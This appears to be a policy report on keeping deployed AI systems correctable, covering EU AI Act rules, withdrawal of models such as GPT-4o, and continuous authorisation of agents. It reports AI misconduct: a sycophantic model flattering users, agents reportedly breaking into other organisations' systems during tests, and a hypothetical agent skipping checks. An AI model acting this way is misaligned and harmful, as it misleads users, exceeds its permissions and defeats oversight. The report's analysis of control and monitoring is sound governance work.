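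The AI Act can support the stricter comparison, with the version originally assessed, because Article 43(4) refers back to what the provider determined at the initial assessment. But Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as "a change", so a provider could conclude that it may judge each update separately. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body that implements the Act, consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has together become substantial. It also says the Commission should weigh this against the extra work for providers. That work would be modest if the provider had kept the assessed version and its test data, but considerable otherwise.

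The FDA's guidance deals with accumulated changes more directly because the impact assessment includes the combined effect of all planned changes. This protection covers only changes included in the plan. A device can also become less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed, in which case there may be no modification to review.

### Change that an agent makes itself

An agent with stored memory can change its behaviour without anyone issuing an update. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyses where anticipated adaptation ends and substantial modification begins. The EU AI Act does not mention agents as a category, but its definition of an AI system includes systems that may adapt after deployment. Nannini and colleagues take this to cover an agent accumulating memory and adjusting to feedback. If they are right, a provider cannot dismiss a change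 in an agent's behaviour just because the model's weights stayed the same.

Under Article 3(23), if a recruitment agent's memories change how it ranks candidates, but only within limits that the provider set and assessed beforehand, the change counts as foreseen. The change is probably substantial if the agent goes outside those limits and becomes less accurate or harder for staff to oversee, or if it begins to do a different job, such as recommending which employees to dismiss.

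The third possibility is that nobody can tell whether a modification has occurred. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift its provider cannot trace does not currently meet the Act's essential requirements. On this reading, a provider cannot avoid its obligations by keeping poor records, because being unable to show whether the system has been modified is itself a failure to comply. This interpretation is persuasive because the Act requires logging, risk management and consistent accuracy, but it is not official. The paper reports that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in behaviour at runtime.

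To track an agent's drift, a provider needs a baseline. It is unclear what that baseline should be, since a test with an empty memory shows only how the agent behaves on its first day. The provider could test the agent with several sets of realistic memories and use the range of results as the baseline. It would then need to save the model version, instructions, tools, memories and test cases, since a change in any of them could explain a difference in later results.

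Even with such a baseline, small changes are hard to measure. Suppose the assessed agent wrongly rejected 4 per cent of suitable candidates in a test, and six months later it rejects 6 per cent. With 500 independent test cases in each round, that is 20 errors against 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{500} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{500}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

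With 2,000 cases in each round it falls to about 0.7 points, so the increase of 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The provider must therefore decide at the first assessment how small a change it will need to detect. If it records only that the agent performed acceptably, no later test can show how much the agent's performance has changed.

The learning exemption is hard to apply to agents. Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out, and keeping notes on a customer's preferences arguably does this. But a provider can claim the exemption only for changes it determined in advance, and the contents of an agent's memory depend on what users later tell it. The provider can limit what the agent stores or which decisions memory may influence, but it cannot list the notes in advance. An FDA plan would have the same problem, because its protocol depends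 on the manufacturer being able to test a modified version before putting it into use, and an agent may act on a note a minute after writing it.

### Systems with no assessed baseline

General-purpose systems present a more basic problem because they usually have no initial conformity assessment. A chat assistant for writing, research and programming is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to choose employees, so its provider has never assessed it for recruitment. Without that assessment, there is no baseline for deciding whether a later change is a "substantial modification".

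For these systems, the Act bases the need for a new approval on a change of purpose. CERRE gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose system to a program that filters CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company has given the system a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs a conformity assessment. In CERRE's second example, all of a company's employees have a general assistant, and people in the personnel department start using it to summarise CVs. Some then ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience, but they still rank the candidates themselves. CERRE considers it unclear whether this company has given the assistant a high-risk purpose.

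Agents make this harder, because an agent with access to a company's files and email could begin sorting applicants as one step in a broader task that nobody described as recruitment. The rule on changed purposes, Article 25(1)(c), assumes that someone decided on the new purpose. CERRE considers it poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk classification partly cover such cases. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that they extend to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A broader classification would bring more agents under the Act, but it wouldn't supply the missing record of their earlier behaviour.

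The model underneath such a system is subject to separate rules, which also fail to cover accumulated memory. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough indicator is the amount of computation used for the modification, with a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. Writing notes to memory involves no training, so it would never count toward this threshold.

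Many agents also fall outside the high-risk rules. Nannini and colleagues determine an agent's legal position from its field of use, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. The online retailer's catalogue agent would probably not be high-risk, even if it had stopped running full checks. If it emailed the payroll file to a supplier, data protection law would apply, but the retailer would have no high-risk approval to renew.

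### How low should the threshold be?

Providers have good reasons to oppose a rule that makes every noticeable change a substantial modification. CERRE argues that companies routinely update AI as they build and maintain it, and that fear of new obligations could discourage them from improving their systems. A low threshold would also make many customers providers under the law. A university whose teachers use a general assistant to draft exam questions might have to meet requirements written for software developers. Small organisations could avoid useful changes or make them without telling anyone.

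Delay can also be dangerous. If a known fault in a medical system causes two errors a week and re-approving the repair takes twelve weeks, patients suffer 24 errors that an immediate update might have prevented. A rule meant to keep systems correctable would then delay a correction. But some repairs introduce new faults, and the hospital example shows that a real improvement in one system can make another less safe.

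Cost is a weaker argument against requiring a new assessment than it first appears. The Blue Guide limits repeat testing, and the provider of a recruitment tool carries out the new assessment itself. Providers also have to monitor high-risk systems after release, so they should already have some of the evidence. The burden is more serious for a business that unexpectedly becomes the provider of someone else's system, because it may have neither the original test data nor the staff to use them.

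It makes more sense to require a new assessment when a system goes outside its tested limits than after a set number of updates or a set amount of code change. A vendor can release a hundred harmless corrections in a month, while a retailer can change who gets a job interview by moving one slider. Providers could update freely within the tested limits, but they would have to compare each version with the one they originally assessed. If an urgent repair took the system outside those limits, they could make the repair first and complete the assessment afterwards. For products that depend on one another, the limits would also have to cover the outputs that other systems use.

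## Can a system in wide use still be withdrawn?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

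OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking future launches.

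OpenAI completed the rollback only five days after the release began because it ran the model itself and still had the previous version. Few people could have come to rely on the update in that time. But the rollback could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, so notes saved during those days may have kept affecting the restored model.

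### Removing a model that people rely on

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-4o had been the default for almost 15 months, and many users protested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was back for all paying users, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman also admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on in their work.

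*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 6 per cent combined this with practical dependence. Some users had built their working methods around GPT-4o's particular behaviour, which a more capable replacement did not reproduce. Because the posts came from a protest hashtag, they help to explain why people objected, but not how common such dependence was among all users.

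The second removal of GPT-4o went more smoothly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said newer models now offered more control over tone, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could use the model in their customised assistants until 3 April.

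The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how much people relied on the model. It may count all ChatGPT users, including free users, who could not select GPT-4o after August 2025. Even 0.1 per cent of 100 million people is 100,000.

No dangerous fault prompted OpenAI to remove GPT-4o in August 2025, so its decision to give in to the protest was mainly commercial. With such a fault, OpenAI would have faced the same protest while every extra day of use did harm. The model's orderly retirement took six months, far longer than a company would have in an emergency.

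A company can also restrict a model without removing it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes this as one of a series of disputes over control of GPT-4o. Switching is less disruptive than removal, but it only helps if the provider can recognise the conversations in which the fault matters.

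### What EU law allows people to stop

OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. The EU AI Act also gives powers to the staff who oversee a system and to public authorities. In the Act, withdrawal means stopping further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have.

| Provision | Who acts | What they must or may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Staff overseeing a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt | None; the provider must build in the means |
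| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply | Immediately |
| Article 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on its performance | Throughout its lifetime |
| Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Report serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
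| Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | Order correction, withdrawal or recall of a non-compliant system that presents a risk | The operator has at most 15 working days |
| Article 93 | European Commission | Request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None fixed |

The reporting periods are maximums, and they start only when the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident. In the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If everyone used the full time allowed, the process would take 43 days: 15 for the provider to report, seven for the authority to respond and 21 for the operator to comply, not counting any longer evaluation by the authority. In a fast-moving case, the provider's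 own duty to act immediately is therefore more important than the official procedure.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. An authority can require the operator to remove that risk without first proving a breach, which helps when an agent has changed after release in a way that no rule anticipated.

Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For a persistent agent, such a change could include emptying its memory to see whether the fault disappears, so a careful provider would copy the memory first.

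Nobody yet knows how well most of this works, because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. National authorities are also behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

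### What the Commission has done since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's demands are called "requests" in Article 93, but it can fine a provider that ignores one. The Commission can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The Act sets no such condition for requesting a model's withdrawal, so in principle the Commission could act quickly.

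So far, the AI Office has requested information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

The Commission has paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that in September the Commission also began looking into an incident in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. Also in September, Commission spokesman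 Thomas Regnier said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. They want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market.

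As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission has not announced the withdrawal or recall of any model.

The legal position is also uncertain because the Act exempts research, and the Hugging Face and Claude incidents happened during tests. Some people familiar with the matter argue that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Even a clear power to withdraw models from the market would be of limited use here, because a developer can keep testing a model that it doesn't sell. Staffing is another constraint, as the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person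 team*).

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o if it had been an open-weight model. Similarly, DeepSeek can stop offering the files for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that NIST has evaluated, but it cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

Model files are easy to store and pass on. The larger Qwen3 model in Hoscilowicz's steerability experiment has 30 billion parameters. They take up 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, but only about 15 in a common compressed form, so the model fits on a memory stick. People also publish modified versions under new names, so it is hard even to list the copies that contain a fault.

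A regulator can still make such a model harder to get and use. It can ask the developer to stop distributing the files and, where the law allows, require hosting sites to remove them. It can also act against cloud companies that run the model for customers, which should work best for the largest models because few people own enough specialised chips to run them at home. Under Article 79, a national authority can act against a business that has built a non-compliant system on an open-weight model, even if the model's developer is in another country.

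These measures affect ordinary users much more than determined attackers. If 95 per cent of a model's use runs through companies that obey a removal order, the order could end nearly all ordinary use but very little criminal use, because criminals can run private copies. That may be good enough if the main danger is bad advice to the public, but probably not if the model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

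Permanent availability also protects users, because no company can suddenly take an open-weight model away from people who depend on it. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, the users who protested its withdrawal could have kept using it. But a fault that nobody found before an open release may also stay in circulation indefinitely.

### When people lose the skills to manage without AI

Even a system that runs entirely on one company's servers may be hard to withdraw if its users can no longer do the work themselves. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how this could happen. Let $H$ be human capability, from 0 to 1, and $D$ the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes according to

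$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first term represents learning. People learn at speed $\alpha$, but only from tasks they still do, and they learn slowly when they know little. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets them start again from nothing. The second term represents how people forget, at speed $\beta$, skills they no longer use.

A second equation determines how much people delegate:

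$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma (K-H) + \delta \bar{D}\right]$$

Here $K$ is the AI's capability. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the people using it, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. It also grows through peer pressure, which depends on average delegation $\bar{D}$ and has strength $\delta$. Together, the two equations describe a feedback loop in which delegating makes people less capable, which gives them more reason to delegate.

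In simulations, human capability stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at $K = 0.85$, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, because a better AI leaves people much worse at the task. They put the critical threshold for $K$ at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions.

They also conclude that recovery after the AI is gone would be extremely slow, on a timescale of about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which equals $100/\alpha$. Their own equation gives a much shorter time if people stop delegating completely. With $D = 0$, the time needed to go from no capability to a level $h$ is

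$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{h+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon(1-h)}$$

For $h = 0.5$ this is about $4.6/\alpha$, more than twenty times shorter, because people learn faster as their skill returns. Someone starting at 0.1 would need about $2.1/\alpha$ to reach the same level. In the model, people can stay trapped for longer only if they continue to delegate. The peer-pressure term allows this even when $K$ is zero, but it is strange to assume that people would copy one another in relying on an AI that can no longer do anything because a regulator has switched it off.

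The threshold is also a result of the model that nobody has observed in practice. Park and colleagues estimate $K$ by dividing an AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023, but a benchmark score is a poor guide to how much of a job an AI can do. The model fits school mathematics results from 15 countries well, but it uses internet adoption to represent delegation, and much else changed in schools between 2003 and 2022.

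There is more direct evidence that people can lose skills, or fail to gain them. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After 12 weeks of working with AI, they found precancerous growths 21 per cent less often without it than they had before. The fall is worrying, but differences between the patients examined before and after could explain part of it.

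In an experiment, students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 during practice later scored 17 per cent lower on an unassisted exam than students who had not used it. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, though it shows that the students learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had. The deficit disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers, so how people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it.

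Both studies measured performance after a period of AI use. Neither figure shows how quickly skill returns with practice, which is what an organisation planning to withdraw a system would most need to know.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious precaution. In the simulations, doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserved 92 per cent more capability than the baseline. That is a relative gain, so if baseline capability were 0.16, capability with practice would still be only about 0.31. An organisation would do better to test whether its staff can still do the work than to assume a fixed share of practice is enough.

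### Intervention capacity

A stop button is therefore only one part of being able to stop a system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of routes to catastrophe, describe the wider ability as intervention capacity. It has four main requirements:

- People can observe what the system is doing.
- They can identify which components are responsible.
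- Someone has effective authority to act.
- They can interrupt those components while essential services continue.

OpenAI met all four conditions when it rolled back the sycophantic ChatGPT update. It saw the problem within days, knew which update had caused it, had full authority to withdraw it, and could keep ChatGPT running on the previous version. With an open-weight model, people may find the fault and trace it to the original files, but no one has authority over every copy.

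In the earlier example of a hospital with four linked AI systems, observation and identification are the weak points. An update to one system makes another raise the alarm too late, although each appears to work properly on its own. If the hospital switches off the updated system, the other three keep running and may still use its old scores. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to.

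Dependence matters most for the last requirement. Suppose the online retailer's agents merge 1,000 supplier files a day, and its remaining staff can merge 200 by hand. The retailer has the authority and technical means to stop the agents immediately, but doing so would leave 800 files a day unmerged, or 12,000 after 15 working days. Its managers would therefore be under pressure to keep using agents they knew to be faulty. NIST's provision for deactivating AI systems assumes that the organisation has already solved this problem.

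A second AI system can provide a fallback only if it doesn't share the first system's fault. If two companies' products run on the same underlying model, a regulator that withdraws the model disables both. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that automatic limits can stop an action before anyone understands the danger. This makes early detection less important, but someone must still decide in advance which actions to block.

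The framework is a useful checklist, but it includes no method for scoring the requirements or weighing them against one another, and no data on how often interventions fail.

### How much outside authority exists?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI or, in one case, nuclear materials. One point of comparison is whether outsiders have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the system. Rost calls this corrigibility, applying the term to institutions.

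| Arrangement | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| FDA regulation of medical AI | Strong | The agency can order recalls and require changes |
| EU AI Act | Adequate | Authorities can withdraw systems, but many countries lack the capacity to enforce this |
| Sentencing software in US states | Adequate | Courts and local governments have restricted or dropped such tools |
| International nuclear safeguards | Strained | Countries can leave the treaty, and enforcement depends on the UN Security Council |
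| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Strained | Companies can correct their own systems, but no outsider can compel them to |
| UK AI Security Institute | Failing | It cannot require changes to a model or block its release |

The ratings are one person's judgements, and some are debatable. The voluntary commitments rate higher than the UK institute because companies can correct themselves, but the question is about outside authority. Judged only on that, the commitments should arguably fail too, and Rost accepts that a reviewer could take this view. The institute's rating reflects its legal powers, not the quality of its tests.

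The rating "adequate" seems generous for the EU's high-risk rules, since Rost reserves it for arrangements with only minor gaps and also finds that most member states lack the capacity to enforce them. The rating is easier to defend for general-purpose models, now that the Commission can demand a withdrawal and fine a company that refuses, though it has not yet used that power.

The FDA's strong rating also has limits. Rost reports that its monitoring of devices after release is weaker than its review beforehand, and that staff cuts of about 15 per cent have raised concerns about its capacity for reviews. The question about authority also doesn't cover how much users depend on a system. If the FDA recalled software that a hospital used to monitor patients, the hospital would immediately need enough trained nurses to do the monitoring.

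## How could permission follow a system's current state?

Withdrawal is disruptive partly because it ends every use of a system at once. A less drastic approach is to base permission on evidence about the system's current state and withdraw only the permissions that evidence no longer supports. Expiring approvals, staged release, updated safety cases and continuous authorisation are all meant to do this, unlike the one-time certificates in Singh's model.

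### How long should an approval last?

An approval with an end date lapses if nobody acts. If the online retailer approves its agents for 60 days, they stop after that unless a manager renews the approval, whereas indefinite approval would let them run until a manager stopped them. This helps against drift, which may never produce a single event that prompts a review. Time-limited approvals are well tried outside AI. The EU, for instance, approves some medicines on incomplete data for one year at a time.

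In software security, an approval may last only minutes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) recounts an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An agent gets approval for a purchase, the company then cuts the user's spending limit, and the purchase still goes ahead on the old approval. OWASP recommends rechecking each action and giving agents time-limited permissions for a single task.

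A renewal is only as reliable as the test it is based on, so the retailer would have to test its agents with the memories they hold at the time of renewal. If the paperwork is late, an end date can also stop a system that works well.

A fixed period also ignores how fast the system changes. Tallam's governance-load score, which is higher for layers that change often, affect the rest of the agent strongly and are hard to reverse or see, is a rough guide to which layers need the closest attention. It rests on these inputs:

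| Layer | Rate of change | Effect on the rest | Reversibility | Visibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights changed in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

With the score's small constant set at 0.05, the calculations for memory and self-description are

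$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8 \times (1-0.35)}{0.55 + 0.05} \approx 0.61, \qquad \frac{1.0 \times 0.5 \times (1-0.95)}{1.00 + 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

Nobody has measured these inputs, and the ranking depends on them. If weights changed half as often as Tallam supposes, their score would be 0.45 and memory would rank first. The score is more useful for comparing remedies than for ranking. For example, if keeping dated copies of the memory raised its reversibility from 0.35 to 0.80, memory's score would fall to about 0.19.

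Tallam proposes basing the interval between reviews on the deepest layer that is still changing, so that an operator does not check only the system's self-description while its memory changes. But the deepest layer isn't always the one that changes fastest. An agent might write notes every hour and retrain itself once a month, and under a literal reading of the rule, it would be reviewed only monthly. It makes more sense to review each changing layer on its own schedule, as Tallam's more detailed advice suggests.

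The score also leaves out the cost of a review and the harm a fault can do, so it cannot produce a number of days. A simple model can. Suppose a review costs $c$ and always finds the fault, faults arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, and each does harm worth $h$ per day until the next review. With $T$ days between reviews, a fault lasts $T/2$ days on average, so the daily cost is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

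If a review costs \$2,000, a fault arises every 200 days and each fault does \$500 of harm a day, the best interval between reviews is 40 days. If the harm is four times as great, the best interval is 20 days. A retailer would have to guess the fault rate for a new agent, but it could revise the guess after each review.

### Release in stages

In a staged release, the developer or operator starts with few users or limited powers and sets conditions for each expansion. Developers already do this with models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, publishing a larger version each time. The US executive order of June 2026 allows for a period when only trusted partners have access.

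With an agent, the stages can be levels of authority. Shajari compares this to a new employee who starts with supervised work and gains responsibility by doing it well. A trading agent might begin with simulated money, then make small trades with a person's approval, and later make them alone. The agent may ask for promotion, but the evidence should come from sources it does not control, such as protected logs, hidden tests or human reviewers. Shajari also suggests that demotion may need to be faster than promotion. The paper includes no test of this staged expansion.

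Good results at one stage may be weak evidence of how a system will behave at the next. Simulated trading, for example, doesn't fully reproduce the losses and delays of a real market. A short stage will also miss a fault that appears only after an agent has accumulated six months of memory. An operator can return an agent to an earlier stage only while the operator still controls it, so staging gives little protection after a developer has published a model's weights.

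### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case states the conditions behind an approval. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to a given context, so a new context can invalidate the argument even if the system has not changed.

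*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to keep such a case current. The operator links each claim to measurements with alert thresholds, compares each new version with the previous one, and dates the evidence so that anyone can trace it to the version tested. The retailer might claim that its agent runs a full check before at least 99 per cent of catalogue merges. If the logged share fell to 90 per cent, the claim would fail, and so would any part of the argument that relied on it.

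The operator should also decide in advance when the safety case stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. It recommends re-evaluating after events such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. It also recommends stating the model version, context and capability level beyond which the case no longer holds. An agent's growing memory would not trigger re-evaluation or cross these limits unless whoever wrote the case counted memory as part of the context.

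Developers already write safety cases, and Google DeepMind's framework includes updating them after release. But updating a safety case does not by itself stop a system from doing anything. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) proposes linking the safety case to the system's permissions, for agents that write software. Depending on the current evidence, an agent might be allowed to prepare a change but not merge it, or to merge it but not deploy it. If a change made some of that evidence out of date, the agent would automatically lose some of its permissions. Britto presents this as a research agenda and has not built it.

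Levy and Berger (2026) have built a small part of such a system, which they describe in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*. Staff in an aerospace company's legal department had made an agent and begun using it for sensitive work, but when asked, nobody knew how they would find out if it stopped working properly. Levy and Berger propose giving each agent a "readiness contract", a list of conditions such as working tools, current source documents, correctly structured output and a named owner. Software would check these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, and could restrict an important agent until it met them.

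Levy and Berger's prototype is a chatbot that audits descriptions and records of other agents. It gave the expected verdict in all six scenarios, which they had written themselves. Where it lacked evidence, it reported that readiness was unknown, which is safer than treating missing evidence as a good sign. It needs an external scheduler to run continuously, and it can drift like the agents it audits. Levy and Berger warn that frequent checks add cost and noise, so they recommend stricter checks for agents that do more important work.

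### Continuous authorisation

Shajari's proposal, called ACCA for short, takes the idea furthest. Software recalculates what an agent may do whenever a relevant change comes to light:

1. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling, the most it may ever do. Any consequential action not on the list is forbidden.
2. The software records evidence, such as test results, monitor readings and human reviews, along with the conditions under which each item holds.
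3. It uses the evidence that still counts to decide which claims it can support, such as "this model is reliable for this task".
4. A policy, which people also set in advance, converts the supported claims into current permissions, always within the ceiling.
5. A gate outside the agent's control checks each consequential action against those permissions.

The main innovation is in how the software decides which evidence still counts. If $E_t$ is all the evidence at time $t$ and $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, the evidence that counts is

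$$E_t^* = \{\, e \in E_t : \text{Valid}(e,t) \text{ and } \text{Applicable}(e, X_t) \,\}$$

Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if present conditions match those it depends on. For example, a valid test of last month's agent may no longer apply if the agent has changed since then.

An agent's authority can fall because it has a new model, prompt, tool, skill or memory. It can also fall when the agent is unchanged, such as when a data feed fails, markets become unusually volatile, or a monitor detects odd behaviour. The software records which conditions each piece of evidence and each permission depends on, so it can ignore changes that affect neither. Authority returns when the old conditions return or new evidence supports the claims again. Only the people responsible can change the ceiling on the agent's authority, however good the evidence is.

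An approval can go out of date while the action waits in a queue. ACCA therefore gives each set of permissions a version number and attaches it to every approved action. If the permissions change before the action takes effect, the numbers no longer match and the gate blocks it.

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program, with a simulated broker, and tested six situations:

| Situation | Result |
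|---|---|
| The agent asked to trade options, though its permissions covered only certain shares | The gate refused |
| A less thoroughly tested model replaced the original | The agent's authority fell |
| The market entered conditions that the evidence did not cover | The order limit fell from \$10,000 to \$1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated trades; its authority returned when the market did |
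| The same kind of change occurred under a more tolerant policy | The agent kept trading live, with a limit of \$5,000 |
| Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changed |
| The agent submitted an order approved before its authority fell | The gate refused before the order reached the broker |

The software followed its rules in every test scenario. But Shajari wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and fed each change directly to the software. The tests therefore do not show whether monitors would notice such changes in real use, or whether the map of dependencies was complete. They included no agent that learned or built up memories, and no comparison with a well-designed alternative. Shajari has patent applications pending on related methods, which is a reason to want independent tests.

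Shajari found that recalculating an agent's authority took less than four millionths of a second, though this was in a security setting rather than the trading one and excluded the time needed to gather evidence. Most of the work is therefore likely to be running new tests each time the old ones stop applying.

### A payment agent with new memories and a new tool

Suppose the retailer also has an agent that pays suppliers. The finance director has set a ceiling of \$5,000 per payment, limited payments to approved suppliers, and not allowed the agent to edit supplier records. Under the current policy, the agent can pay invoices of up to \$1,000 on its own but needs a clerk's approval for larger ones.

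Two pieces of evidence support these permissions. A test in January showed that the agent reliably matched invoices to orders, using memories drawn from the retailer's order history. A security review found that the agent could not redirect money to a new account, because it had no way to change a supplier's bank details.

By May, the agent has stored notes from suppliers' emails, including a note that one supplier's invoices need no checking. An IT employee has also given it a tool for updating supplier records. A fraudster could exploit these changes together by emailing new bank details and then an invoice. The January test and the security review are still genuine, but neither describes the agent as it is now.

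| Permission | Evidence behind it | Status of the evidence | New permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and draft payments | Tests of document access | Still applies | Unchanged |
| Pay up to \$1,000 alone | January test | Lapsed, because it did not cover notes from outside emails | A clerk approves each payment and checks the account number |
| Pay \$1,000 to \$5,000 with approval | January test and security review | Both lapsed | Suspended |
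| Edit bank details | None | None to lapse | Refused, as before |

The software lowers these permissions automatically, applying responses the finance director chose in advance, but people must restore them. A tester from outside the team that runs the agent repeats the January test with the agent's current memories. A security specialist either removes the new tool or confirms that the gate blocks it, which may take only an afternoon. If the retailer wants the agent to edit bank details, the finance director must raise the ceiling, however well the agent has performed.

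*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which each grant of authority would list the kinds of change it can survive. If the finance director's list did not include new tools and the agent gained one, the software would suspend the whole grant before the next payment, even one of \$5. Zhang and Zhang reason that the director approved a particular agent, and limiting the changed agent to small payments does not make it the same one. Tallam makes a related distinction between permission to act and permission to "become".

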